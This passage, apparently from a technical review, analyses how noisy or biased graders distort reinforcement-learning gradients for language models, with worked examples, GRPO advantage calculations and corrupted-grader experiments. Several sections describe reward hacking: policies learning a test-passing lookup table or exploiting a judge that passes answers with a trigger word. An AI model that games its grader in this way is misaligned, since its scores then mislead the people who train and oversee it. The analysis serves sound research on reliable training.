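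Multiplying all the scores by a constant does not help. It raises their variance, but it increases the signal and the sampling noise in the gradient by the same factor, and it did not change the results in preliminary experiments. If the informative differences occur on rare outputs, most groups of rollouts contain none of those outputs, whatever the scale.

### Agreement at the start of training

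The cosine between the proxy and true gradients depends on the current policy, so it can change during training. Under exact gradient ascent on the proxy, the true reward changes at the rate $\nabla V_{\text{true}} \cdot \nabla V_{\text{proxy}}$. The true reward peaks when this product and the cosine change from positive to negative.

The sorting example shows how much the cosine can change without any sampling noise. Suppose the softmax policy from the previous section is trained by following the exact proxy gradient in small steps, with the reward for the lookup table still at 1.2. The cosine between the two gradients is 0.70 at the start, when half of the policy's outputs fail the tests and training mainly makes failures rarer. It falls to zero when the correct function has a probability of about 0.47, and to about −0.5 by the time the lookup table accounts for 52% of outputs. The grader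 and the 69-degree angle between the two rewards stay the same throughout.

The reversal happens because each output's term in the gradient is proportional to its current probability. While failures are common, the difference between failing and passing dominates the gradient, and the grader's small preference for the lookup table over the correct function has little effect. Once failures are rare, that preference determines the gradient's direction. A larger sample at the first checkpoint would only have made the estimate of 0.70 more precise, so detecting the reversal requires computing the gradient again at later checkpoints.

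## What grading errors do to the estimated direction

Graders that only pass or fail an output can make two mistakes. They can reject a correct output, as when a program marks 12/36 wrong because the reference answer is 1/3, or they can accept a wrong one. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, cite measurements of both. On one set of mathematics problems, more than 38% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected were correct. Language models used as judges had false positive rates of 35% to 66.8% on answers that began with "Let's solve this problem step by step".

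The two figures have different denominators. The judges' figure is the share of wrong answers that pass, which is the false positive rate $\rho_0$. The checker's figure is the share of rejected answers that were correct. The false negative rate $\rho_1$ is instead the share of correct answers that fail. If the checker rejects half of all answers and never passes a wrong one, its 38% figure corresponds to a $\rho_1$ of about 28%.

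### The two-rate model

Cai and colleagues treat the grader as a noisy channel. Let $R^*$ be the true reward, 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, and let $R$ be the reward that the trainer observes. A correct output passes with probability $1 - \rho_1$ and a wrong one with probability $\rho_0$. Because $R^*$ is either 0 or 1, one formula covers both cases:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid R^*] = R^*(1 - \rho_1) + (1 - R^*)\rho_0 = (1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1)R^* + \rho_0 = J R^* + \rho_0.$$

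$J$ is the probability that a correct output passes minus the probability that a wrong one does. The model assumes that these two probabilities are the same for every prompt and output, and that, among equally correct outputs, the grader's errors don't depend on the output's content.

Under these assumptions, the effect on the policy gradient takes one line. Write $s$ for the score $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ and $V^*$ for the expected true reward. Then

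$$\mathbb{E}[R\,s] = J\,\mathbb{E}[R^* s] + \rho_0\,\mathbb{E}[s] = J\,\nabla_\theta V^*,$$

because the average score is zero. The errors shrink the expected gradient by the factor $J$ and leave its direction unchanged. In the sorting example, the gradient of expected true reward was (−0.15, 0.21, −0.06) for the failing program, the correct function and the lookup table. If the grader errs at random with $\rho_0 = 0.1$ and $\rho_1 = 0.2$, the expected rewards are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and the gradient becomes (−0.105, 0.147, −0.042), exactly 0.7 times as long.

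Under the model used by Cai and colleagues, uncorrected rewards shorten the expected gradient but don't change its direction. They call this gradient biased, but a higher learning rate makes up the difference in length. They also prove that subtracting the group mean preserves the expected direction and scales the expected gradient by $(G-1)/G$, as it does with a perfect grader.

Errors of this kind cannot produce over-optimisation on a single prompt while $J$ is positive. If the policy solves the prompt with probability $p$, the observed pass rate is

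$$q = \rho_0 + Jp,$$

so the proxy and true rewards rise and fall together. The observed level is still misleading. With the rates above, a policy that never succeeds has a pass rate of 10%, and a policy that always succeeds has one of 80%.

If $J$ is negative, wrong outputs pass more often than correct ones and the expected gradient points in exactly the opposite direction. Cai and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that $\rho_0 + \rho_1$ is below 1. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) make it central to their analysis in *Rate or Fate?* and note that statisticians know $J$ as Youden's index. A high false positive rate alone does not make $J$ negative. With $\rho_0 = 0.6$, $J$ is 0.1 if $\rho_1 = 0.3$ and −0.1 if $\rho_1 = 0.5$. A developer could fix the grader with negative $J$ by inverting every verdict, but would need outputs of known correctness to detect the problem.

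### The cost in rollouts

A shorter expected gradient is harder to distinguish from sampling noise. Suppose that the trainer averages $N$ rollouts and uses the mean observed reward $q$ as the baseline. Each rollout contributes $(R - q)\,s$, and the average contribution is $J\,\nabla_\theta V^*$. If the lengths of the scores are unrelated to the rewards, the average squared length of a contribution is $q(1-q)S$, where $S$ is the average squared length of a score. When the signal in one rollout is small compared with its noise,

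$$\mathrm{SNR} \approx \frac{N J^2\, \lVert \nabla_\theta V^* \rVert^2}{q(1-q)\,S}.$$

For a perfect grader, $J = 1$ and $q = p$. Keeping the signal-to-noise ratio constant, and with it the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient, therefore takes

$$M = \frac{q(1-q)}{p(1-p)\,J^2}$$

times as many rollouts. The table gives $M$ for three graders with the same $J$ of 0.7.

| True pass rate p | ρ0 = 0.1, ρ1 = 0.2 | ρ0 = 0.3, ρ1 = 0 | ρ0 = 0, ρ1 = 0.3 |
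|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10.5 | 22.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.98 | 17.5 | 1.4 | 22.4 |

At moderate pass rates, grading errors multiply the number of samples needed for the same precision by about $1/J^2$, and the split between false positives and false negatives hardly matters. The split matters a great deal when the pass rate is very low or very high. False positives raise the number of samples most on hard prompts, where correct outputs are rare and most passes are mistakes. With $\rho_0 = 0.1$, $\rho_1 = 0.2$ and $p = 0.02$, 1.6% of outputs are correct and pass, while 9.8% are wrong and pass, so about six in seven passes are false. False negatives have the same effect on easy prompts, where most failures are mistakes.

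Hard and easy prompts give weak estimates even with a perfect grader. Zhang and colleagues prove that the signal-to-noise ratio is below $4Np(1-p)$ when $p$ is under 1/4 or over 3/4. Their preprint has carried a notice since September 2025 that they are investigating an unspecified issue, so the constant may not hold. A direct argument gives the same scaling at low pass rates. The true gradient is $p$ times the mean score of the correct outputs, so its squared length is proportional to $p^2$, while the noise in one rollout is at least roughly proportional to $p$. The ratio is therefore at most about $Np$. For eight rollouts at $p = 0.02$, this limits the cosine to about 0.38, and a grader with $\rho_0 = 0.1$ and $\rho_1 = 0.2$ lowers the limit to about 0.12.

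A noisy grader can also hide how little the trainer is learning from such a prompt. With a perfect grader, 85% of groups of eight at $p = 0.02$ contain no pass and contribute nothing. With the noisy grader, only 38% contribute nothing. Most of the additional contributing groups contain only false passes, so the increase might be mistaken for progress.

### A false pass in a GRPO group

GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards gives isolated errors a large weight. Suppose that all eight rollouts in a group are wrong and the grader passes one of them. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the false pass has an advantage of

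$$\frac{1 - 0.125}{0.331} = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.65,$$

while each of the other seven has −0.38. (Implementations that use the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven, give 2.47.) In an evenly split group, a correct output that passes has an advantage of only 1. With $\rho_0 = 0.05$, the grader passes at least one output in 34% of all-wrong groups of eight, since $1 - 0.95^8 = 0.34$. In general, a lone pass in a group of $G$ has an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$. For groups of 64 this is 7.9, and 96% of all-wrong groups contain at least one false pass.

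The group's total update is less extreme than this suggests. By Bay and Yearick's identity, it scales with the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is 0.33 for a group with one pass and 0.5 for an evenly split group. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the factors would be 0.11 and 0.25, so standardising raises the weight of a group with one pass from 44% to 66% of an evenly split group's. The increase is the same whether the lone pass is false or correct, because the trainer cannot distinguish the two, and a lone correct output may be the most useful rollout in the batch. In groups where every rollout is correct, a lone false negative has an advantage of −2.65.

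If every output the policy can produce is wrong, random false passes push it in directions that average to zero. They add noise without a consistent bias. Cai and colleagues guarantee the expected direction only for subtracting the mean, but for rewards of 0 and 1 the guarantee extends to standardising. A rollout's advantage depends on its own reward and on the rewards of the other rollouts, which are independent of its score. Let $h(1)$ and $h(0)$ be the average advantages of passing and failing rollouts. The expected contribution is then

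$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A\,s] = h(1)\,\mathbb{E}[R\,s] + h(0)\,\mathbb{E}[(1-R)\,s] = \big(h(1) - h(0)\big)\,J\,\nabla_\theta V^*.$$

Passing rollouts have a higher average advantage than failing ones, so standardising the rewards changes the length of the expected update on one prompt but not its direction. This argument leaves out GRPO's clipping of token probability ratios, which can change the direction when it takes effect.

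Standardising also reweights the prompts, and noise changes the weights. In the large-group limit, a prompt's weight relative to the gradient of its true reward becomes $J/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ instead of $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. With perfect grading, a prompt that the policy solves 2% of the time has 3.6 times the weight of one it solves half the time, but with $\rho_0 = 0.1$ and $\rho_1 = 0.2$ it has only 1.6 times the weight. Random errors therefore reduce the relative weight GRPO gives to hard prompts. This makes the weights more equal, as they would be in the gradient of average true reward. Cai and colleagues show that standardising cancels any positive rescaling or constant shift of the observed rewards, so rescaling them does not change this effect.

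### Error rates that differ between prompts

Real graders are more reliable on some prompts than on others. If each prompt $x$ has its own $J_x$, the expected gradient without standardising is the average of $J_x \nabla_\theta V^*_x$, so prompts with unreliable grading count for less. Suppose two prompts have true gradients of equal length at right angles. With $J$ equal to 0.9 on one and 0.3 on the other, the combined gradient has a cosine of 0.89 with the intended one. If the second value is −0.3, the cosine is 0.45 and training lowers accuracy on that prompt, even though the average $J$ is positive, at 0.3.

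An incorrect reference answer makes $J_x$ zero or negative. Correct outputs then always fail, and the only outputs that pass are wrong ones that match the reference. The false negative rate is therefore 1 and $J_x = -\rho_0$, where $\rho_0$ is the share of wrong outputs that match the reference.

As long as every $J_x$ is positive, a policy that solves all the prompts still earns the highest expected reward. Reweighting then affects which prompts improve first and how training trades them off when they conflict. A negative $J_x$ changes the goal, because on that prompt the grader gives failures more reward on average than successes.

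### Errors that follow the content of the output

The two-rate model also fails when some wrong outputs are likelier to pass than others. In an appendix, Cai and colleagues separate out the resulting error. Let $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ now be averages over the policy's current outputs for a prompt. The expected gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}[R\,s] = J\,\nabla_\theta V^* + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(R, s \mid R^*)\big].$$

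The covariance is computed separately for correct and wrong outputs. It is zero if the grader's errors are unrelated to the output's content. Otherwise, it points towards the features that the wrongly rewarded outputs share.

The sorting example has this problem. The failing program never passes, and the lookup table always does. They make up 0.5 and 0.2 of the policy's outputs, so $\rho_0 = 0.2/0.7 = 0.29$, $\rho_1 = 0$ and $J = 0.71$. The two terms of the gradient are

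$$J\,\nabla V^* = (-0.107,\ 0.150,\ -0.043), \qquad \text{covariance term} = (-0.143,\ 0,\ +0.143).$$

Their sum is the proxy gradient from the earlier table, (−0.25, 0.15, 0.10). The covariance term is zero for the correct function and moves probability from the failing program to the lookup table. A grader that passed both wrong programs 29% of the time would have the same $J$ but no covariance term, so its gradient would point exactly in the intended direction. $J$ alone therefore doesn't show whether a grader's errors change the gradient's direction.

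On hard prompts, even a small error of this kind can dominate the expected gradient. Suppose the policy answers correctly 2% of the time, 5% of its wrong answers open with a certain phrase, and a judge passes every answer with that phrase but otherwise makes no mistakes. The judge has a $J$ of 0.95, but 4.9% of all outputs are wrong and pass, while only 2% are correct and pass. If the mean scores of these two groups have equal length and are at right angles, the expected gradient has a cosine of only 0.38 with the intended one. Random errors at the same rates would leave the direction unchanged, and 3.6 times as many rollouts would make up for them. With this judge, more rollouts would make the estimate more precise but would not correct its direction.

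A grader's errors can average out in training even if it misjudges the same texts every time, provided there is no pattern in which texts it misjudges. A policy that writes long answers rarely produces the same text twice, so these errors largely cancel across rollouts. Grading a text again would not reveal them. The errors that change the gradient's direction correlate with features that many outputs share, such as an opening phrase, a format or a length. Cai and colleagues suggest checking whether superficial features of an output predict the grader's decisions. If they do, and the same features affect which outputs the policy is likely to generate, the covariance term may be too large to ignore.

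### When noise slows learning and when it reverses it

Shrinking each gradient by $J$ might only slow training, or it might change where training ends. Rad and colleagues study this by treating each prompt as a bandit problem, a choice among a fixed set of options with no later steps. The options are a few recurring approaches to the task, each correct or wrong. In the simplest case there is one correct approach and one wrong one, and the policy chooses the correct one with probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, where $z$ is a single parameter.

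Correct outputs pass more often than wrong ones by $J$, so after standardising their average advantage is higher by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. The expected gradient with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)\,J/\sigma$. A small change in $z$ changes $p$ by a further factor of $p(1-p)$, and with learning rate $\eta$ the pass rate follows

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2.$$

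(The paper writes the same equation for the probability of a wrong output.) If $J$ is positive, the pass rate rises towards 1 from any starting point between 0 and 1. If $J$ is zero, the pass rate does not change systematically, and if $J$ is negative, it falls towards 0. Rad and colleagues call the positive case "rate, not fate", because noise affects the speed of learning but not its end point. A prompt that the policy never solves stays unsolved at any noise level, because there is no correct output to reinforce.

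Dividing the noisy speed by the speed under a perfect grader gives

$$\frac{J\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{M}},$$

where $M$ is the rollout multiplier from above. With $\rho_0 = 0.1$ and $\rho_1 = 0.2$, the pass rate rises at 69% of the noise-free speed when $p = 0.3$ and at 31% when $p = 0.02$. Rad and colleagues give a simpler rule, that a $J$ of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps, although the accompanying formula has the ratio upside down. With both error rates at 0.25, doubling is exact at $p = 0.5$, but at $p = 0.02$ learning is about six times slower.

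The mixture of errors also affects how fast the policy improves late in training. If there are no false negatives, $\sigma$ shrinks as the policy approaches perfection, so standardising magnifies the remaining differences and the policy's error rate falls as $1/t^2$. Any false negatives keep $\sigma$ above zero and slow the decline to $1/t$. At the same $J$, a grader with only false positives should therefore eventually give better results than one with only false negatives. It did worse in the paper's short training runs, which Rad and colleagues take as support for these late rates, although the rates predict the opposite. The equation itself does explain the result, because at $J = 0.3$ and a pass rate of 13%, about where those runs started, learning is 2.3 times as fast with only false negatives as with only false positives.

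A KL penalty makes the end point depend on noise as well. Training settles where the penalty's pull towards the starting pass rate $p_0$ balances the reward:

$$\beta\left(\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\right) = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p(1-p),$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. For illustration, let $p_0 = 0.3$ and $\beta/\eta = 0.1$. With a perfect grader the pass rate settles at about 0.90, and with $\rho_0 = 0.1$ and $\rho_1 = 0.2$ at about 0.81. Longer training doesn't close this gap. When $J$ is negative, the penalty stops the pass rate from falling all the way to zero, but the policy still ends up worse than it began.

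When there are several correct approaches and $J$ is positive, the model predicts that the one with the highest initial probability gradually displaces the others, while the probability of wrong answers spreads more evenly over the wrong approaches. This loss of variety among correct approaches also occurs under perfect grading, and noise only changes its speed. Finite groups add random fluctuations around these paths. The fluctuations shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{G}$ and matter most when $J$ is close to zero and the systematic change is small.

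The main weakness of the model is that it gives all wrong approaches the same false positive rate. Suppose the lookup table always passes the tests, the correct function passes 90% of the time because one test is flaky, and the failing program never passes. At the original probabilities of 0.5 for the failing program, 0.3 for the correct function and 0.2 for the lookup table, $\rho_0$ is 0.29 and $J$ is 0.61, which suggests slower progress towards the right answer. But the lookup table has the highest expected reward, so exact gradient ascent eventually concentrates on it. As the failing program disappears, the lookup table makes up nearly all the wrong outputs, so $\rho_0$ approaches 1 and $J$ falls towards −0.1.

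The equation allows for error rates that change during training, but Rad and colleagues say that it then gives only the direction of learning at each moment. They recommend measuring $J$ early in training. The lookup table shows that one early measurement isn't enough, because training makes the wrong outputs that pass more common.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Persistent errors differ in how much harm they do. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies them by their effect on how fast the true reward rises. Its theory covers a single prompt and a policy that is a softmax of linear functions. It assumes exact gradients, so there is no sampling error, and a fixed proxy reward for each output, so there is no random grading error.

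The classification follows from how the policy's logits, the numbers that the softmax turns into probabilities, change during training. In the simplest case, training on one output has no direct effect on another's logit. The logit of output $y$ then changes at the rate $\pi(y)\,(r(y) - V)$, as in the sorting example, where $r(y)$ is the output's proxy reward and $V$ is the current expected proxy reward. An output's logit therefore rises when its proxy reward is above average, and it rises faster if the output is already common.

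One kind of benign error occurs when an output's proxy reward is below the initial value of $V$. Since $V$ never falls during exact gradient ascent, the output always has a negative advantage and generally attracts no probability. Whether the grader gives it −0.5 or −0.9 therefore makes little difference, unless it is actually the best output. Similar outputs must also have reasonably similar rewards, because outputs that attract probability can raise the logits of similar ones.

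Errors on outputs that the initial policy rarely produces are also benign, because the factor $\pi(y)$ makes their effect small. Shang and colleagues prove that training on the proxy and on the true reward then gives nearly the same policy for a time $T$. The proof requires the initial probability of the misgraded outputs to be below a limit that shrinks as $e^{-10B^2T}$, where $B$ is the length of the longest feature vector. With $B = 1$, an error of size 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, the limit is about one in a million for $T = 1$ and about four in a hundred billion for $T = 2$. Rare errors are safe early in training, but the proof guarantees little about long runs, where over-optimisation appears.

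A grading error can be harmful if it gives a bad output a higher proxy reward than the best output, the familiar case in which maximising the proxy leads to reward hacking. It can also be harmful if the bad output's proxy reward is lower than the best output's but still above average. If the initial policy produces the bad output more often than the best one, the policy may concentrate on the bad output first. Once the policy is concentrated on one output, the gradient almost vanishes and progress stalls.

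The same mechanism can make an error beneficial. Suppose the best output has a true reward of 1 and an initial probability of 0.01, and a mediocre output has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.3. The remaining 0.69 is spread evenly over 690 bad outputs, each with a reward of −1. Under the true reward, $V$ is −0.44. The logit of the mediocre output rises at a rate of 0.372 and that of the best output at only 0.014, so the probability of the best output initially falls by about 10% per unit of time. If the grader wrongly gives the mediocre output −1 as well, $V$ is −0.98 and only the best output has a positive advantage. Its probability rises from the start, by about 2% per unit of time.

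Shang and colleagues prove that the mediocre output can cause an arbitrarily long delay if the best output is rare enough. If the best output has initial probability $\pi_0$, getting past the mediocre one takes at least on the order of $\pi_0^{-14/13}$ units of time, while training with the error takes at most on the order of $\pi_0^{-1}$. The guaranteed ratio between these times grows slowly as $\pi_0$ shrinks. Ignoring constants, it is only about 3 at a probability of one in a million, although the actual delay may be longer. The policy may never reach the best output if its features and those of the mediocre output point in opposing directions, but if they point in similar directions, moving towards the mediocre output need not obstruct progress.

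A grading error can help training even when it makes the proxy gradient disagree sharply with the true gradient. In the example, the two gradients with respect to the logits have a cosine of −0.25. The first steps on the proxy reduce the true reward because they take probability away from the mediocre output, but training on the proxy avoids the stall. Following the true gradient may lead to a plateau, so agreement with it at one checkpoint is not enough to predict how well training will go.

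To test the theory, Shang and colleagues trained each of four small language models with 13 reward models, using another reward model as the true reward. They tried to predict which reward models would raise the true reward most. Their modified version of ranking accuracy ignores a mistake if the inferior answer still scores below the policy's average, since the theory implies that this answer won't gain probability. It usually predicted the outcome better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with the rise in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to errors on improbable answers did not help consistently, so the experimental evidence that these errors are benign is weaker.

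They also tested partial credit with a 1.7-billion-parameter model that had to satisfy two constraints in each answer. One grader gave 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave 1 only when the answer satisfied both. If the true reward counts only complete success, partial credit is an error that favours half-correct answers. When one constraint was much easier than the other at the start, partial credit could lead the policy to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing grader led it to learn both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both graders usually worked. Exceptions included cases with very unequal constraints in which the policy learned both quickly with partial credit but failed to with the all-or-nothing grader. If the policy almost never succeeds completely, an all-or-nothing grader gives nearly every group of answers only zeros, which provide no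 learning signal, and Shang and colleagues cite evidence that it works better to begin with partial credit and switch later.

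## Training with deliberately corrupted graders

Natural graders are poorly suited to testing the theory of random errors because nobody knows their exact error rates. Several groups have therefore taken a reliable grader, flipped its verdicts at a chosen rate during training, and measured the trained policy with the uncorrupted grader.

### Flipped test results in code generation

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained the language model Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with three unit tests each. They used 374 problems for training and 90 for validation. The reward was the share of tests passed. They trained the model using GRPO with 16 rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty.

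In the main experiment, the trainer had a fixed probability of inverting every test result for all 16 rollouts of a prompt together. It made a new draw each time the prompt came up, so the errors were random rather than persistent. Both error rates equal the flip probability, so $J$ is 1 minus twice that probability. The rewards below are averages of two evaluations late in training.

| Share of groups flipped | J | Runs | Validation reward | Difference from clean training, in points (95% interval) |
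|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 4 | 0.890 | |
| 0.10 | 0.8 | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 0.20 | 0.6 | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 0.30 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 0.40 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 0.50 | 0.0 | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

Before training, the model scored 0.487. The observed loss stayed within 1 point at every tested rate up to 20%, but Plesner and colleagues say this does not establish a general threshold. The interval at 20% includes losses of up to 2.9 points. The intervals also cover only the variation between runs on the same 90 problems, so they don't show how much the result would change on new ones.

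In the runs at 50%, the reward was not entirely random, because the trainer never flipped the 0.25 penalty for an answer without a code block. The policy could therefore still learn to produce code. The best reward in these runs averaged 0.599, above the untrained model's score, but the average later fell to 0.355.

A smaller check used GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and a variant of GRPO. The model scored 0.540 before training, 0.600 after clean training and 0.603 after training with 30% of groups flipped. These scores show only that learning was possible, because each setting had a single run and the score came from that run's best checkpoint.

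### Where the errors fall within a group

Plesner and colleagues compared four ways of flipping 10% of test results: all the results for a prompt together, one test's results for every rollout in the group, all the results of a single rollout, and each result independently. The false positive and false negative rates for individual test results are the same in all four cases.

| Results that flip together | Best reward, Qwen3 8B | Best reward, GLM4 9B |
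|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All tests, all rollouts in the group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test, all rollouts in the group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests, one rollout | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Each result independently | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Errors shared by the whole group did less harm than errors that affected rollouts separately. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, but the pattern was the same for both models.

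Unanimous groups are a likely explanation. Suppose all 16 programs pass all three tests. Flipping the whole group changes every reward from 1 to 0, and flipping one test for everyone changes every reward to 2/3. In both cases the rewards remain equal, so the group contributes no gradient, just as it would under clean grading. If the trainer instead flips each rollout's reward independently with probability 0.1, the chance that the rewards differ is $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or 81%, and when they differ, the group contributes a gradient that is entirely noise. Unanimous groups become common late in training, when most programs pass.

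A further experiment tested 25 combinations of false positive and false negative rates, but its design could not show which error does more harm. For each group, the trainer decided at random whether to fail all correct results and, separately, whether to pass all wrong ones. If it did only one of these, every rollout in the group received the same reward and the gradient vanished, and if it did both, the advantages changed sign. Swapping the two rates therefore leaves the distribution of advantages unchanged, apart from a negligible effect of the format penalty. Measured rewards still differed by up to 2.6 points (0.886 against 0.860) between runs with swapped rates, which gives an idea of how much single runs vary by chance.

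### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

Replacing the test results with a language model's predictions of them had a larger effect than most random flips. The policy reached a best reward of 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined to 0.652 while the judge's own scores rose, as in over-optimisation. Both judges recognised more than 90% of correct results. Plesner and colleagues ran each judge once and measured each only on the outputs of the policy it trained, so the comparison doesn't identify which property of the weaker judge caused the decline.

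*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment by Egashira and colleagues that isolates the cause better. A policy trained with a grader that wrongly passed answers containing the word "python" solved 0.6% of arithmetic tasks, against 85.6% after clean training. When the word earned a pass only half the time, the policy did not learn to exploit it. Random flips are not tied to any feature of the answers that the policy could learn to exploit.

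### More rollouts against more noise

If random errors only weaken the gradient, more rollouts should make up for them. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, tested this with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. They set each of the two error rates to 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 and used 8, 16 or 32 rollouts per prompt. They trained each model once with each of the 108 combinations, for one pass through the data.

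Accuracy rose with the number of rollouts at every noise level, but the gap between noisy and clean training remained. Mitsuhashi and colleagues conclude that compute cannot replace an accurate grader and that false negatives do more harm than false positives. They summarise the final accuracy of the larger model with a fitted formula, which in the notation used here is

$$0.508 + 0.565\rho_0 + 0.577\rho_1 - 0.936\rho_0^2 - 1.978\rho_0\rho_1 - 1.052\rho_1^2 + 0.0344\log_2 G.$$

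The accuracy predicted by the formula peaks at a false positive rate of about 0.3 with no false negatives, where it is 8.5 points higher than with a perfect grader (the paper gives roughly 7). Mitsuhashi and colleagues infer that a moderate rate of false positives helps while false negatives always hurt. But the same formula predicts a gain of 7.9 points with no false positives and a false negative rate of 0.27. Its coefficients for the two error rates are so similar that the prediction depends almost entirely on the sum of the rates, and so on $J$.

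The predicted gain is probably an artefact of fitting a parabola. If accuracy stays nearly flat at low noise and drops steeply as $J$ approaches zero, the fitted parabola will tend to rise before it falls. The formula leaves about a fifth of the variance unexplained, each grid point is a single run, and the authors advise caution about this optimum.

The evidence that false negatives do more harm than false positives is also weak. When one error rate is 0.5 and the other is zero, the formula for the larger model gives an accuracy 2.3 points lower for false negatives, but the formula for the smaller model gives an accuracy 4.4 points lower for false positives.

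Additional runs in the appendix, with equal error rates and between 4 and 64 rollouts, complicate the claim about compute. For the larger model, 64 rollouts at 30% noise gave higher final accuracy than 4 rollouts with a perfect grader. For the smaller model, this held even at 40% noise. Extra rollouts can therefore raise a noisy run to the accuracy of a clean run with fewer rollouts, although noise still lowers accuracy when both runs use the same number.

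At 30% noise, $J$ is 0.4, so the $1/J^2$ rule requires about 6 times as many rollouts, well below the 16-fold increase in the experiment. At 40% noise, it requires 25 times as many, but 16 times was enough. However, groups of four are a weak standard of comparison because their baselines are noisy and all the rollouts in a group often receive the same grade.

The persistent gap does not refute the prediction of Rad and colleagues that noise changes the speed of learning but not its end point, because that prediction assumes unlimited training and no KL penalty. These runs lasted one pass and had a small penalty. Mitsuhashi and colleagues stopped after one pass because the training reward had levelled off. If this was the corrupted reward, the levelling off is weak evidence that learning had finished, because with both error rates at 0.4 a ten-point rise in accuracy raises the corrupted reward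 by only two points. Their learning curves show that noisy runs needed considerably more steps to approach their final accuracy.

### On either side of J = 0

Rad and colleagues varied $J$ directly and included a negative value. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems for two passes, or 1,410 gradient steps, using groups of eight and no KL penalty. They ran every setting five times and tested the policies on 594 other problems. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of these on the first attempt.

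| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

Accuracy changed in the direction the theory predicts. It rose in every setting with positive $J$, barely changed when $J$ was zero, and collapsed when wrong programs were slightly more likely to pass than correct ones. The runs were too short to show whether all settings with positive $J$ would eventually reach the same accuracy.

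Accuracy collapsed much faster than the equation for a single prompt predicts. At a pass rate of 12.8%, the equation predicts that a grader with these error rates should lower the pass rate about one-fifteenth as fast as a perfect grader raises it. But accuracy fell by 12.6 points in the time the perfect grader took to raise it by 8.0. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing policies may write answers that exceed the length limit. The training software gives these answers a reward of zero, which adds false negatives and makes $J$ more negative. The equation also leaves out transfer between prompts, through which a habit such as never finishing an answer can spread from one prompt to all the others.

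### Training on random rewards

At $J = 0$ the grader provides no information, and the expected gradient is zero. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) nevertheless found that GRPO with randomly assigned rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, the Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent competition.

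Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested four training algorithms by using random rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset. Performance stayed flat under RLOO, which is REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline, and under REBEL, which approximates a related form of the policy gradient by regression. Both improved the model when the rewards were correct. Under PPO and GRPO, random rewards changed performance considerably, and GRPO improved the model with one random seed and harmed it with another.

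A further experiment, without language, used a choice between two options with equal average reward. REINFORCE favoured neither, while GRPO favoured whichever was more likely at the start. The results from *Spurious Rewards* can therefore arise from the difference between GRPO's update and the true policy gradient, so they don't show that random rewards contain a hidden signal.

Oertell and colleagues attribute this difference to features such as clipping and normalisation. Dividing by the standard deviation cannot produce the difference on its own, because it only rescales a prompt's expected update, which is zero here.

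### How clipping moves a policy without information

PPO and GRPO usually sample a large batch of rollouts and then make several updates with it. The settings of Plesner and colleagues, for example, imply eight updates of 96 rollouts for each batch of 768. During these updates the trainer tracks the ratio $w$ of each token's current probability to its probability when the batch was sampled. For a token with advantage $A$, the trainer maximises

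$$\min\big(wA,\ \mathrm{clip}(w,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

where clip replaces a ratio outside the limits with the nearest limit, and $\varepsilon$ is typically 0.2.

In the first update every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect and random rewards give an update that is zero on average. The rewards drawn still move the policy in a random direction, so in later updates the ratios differ from 1 and clipping can take effect.

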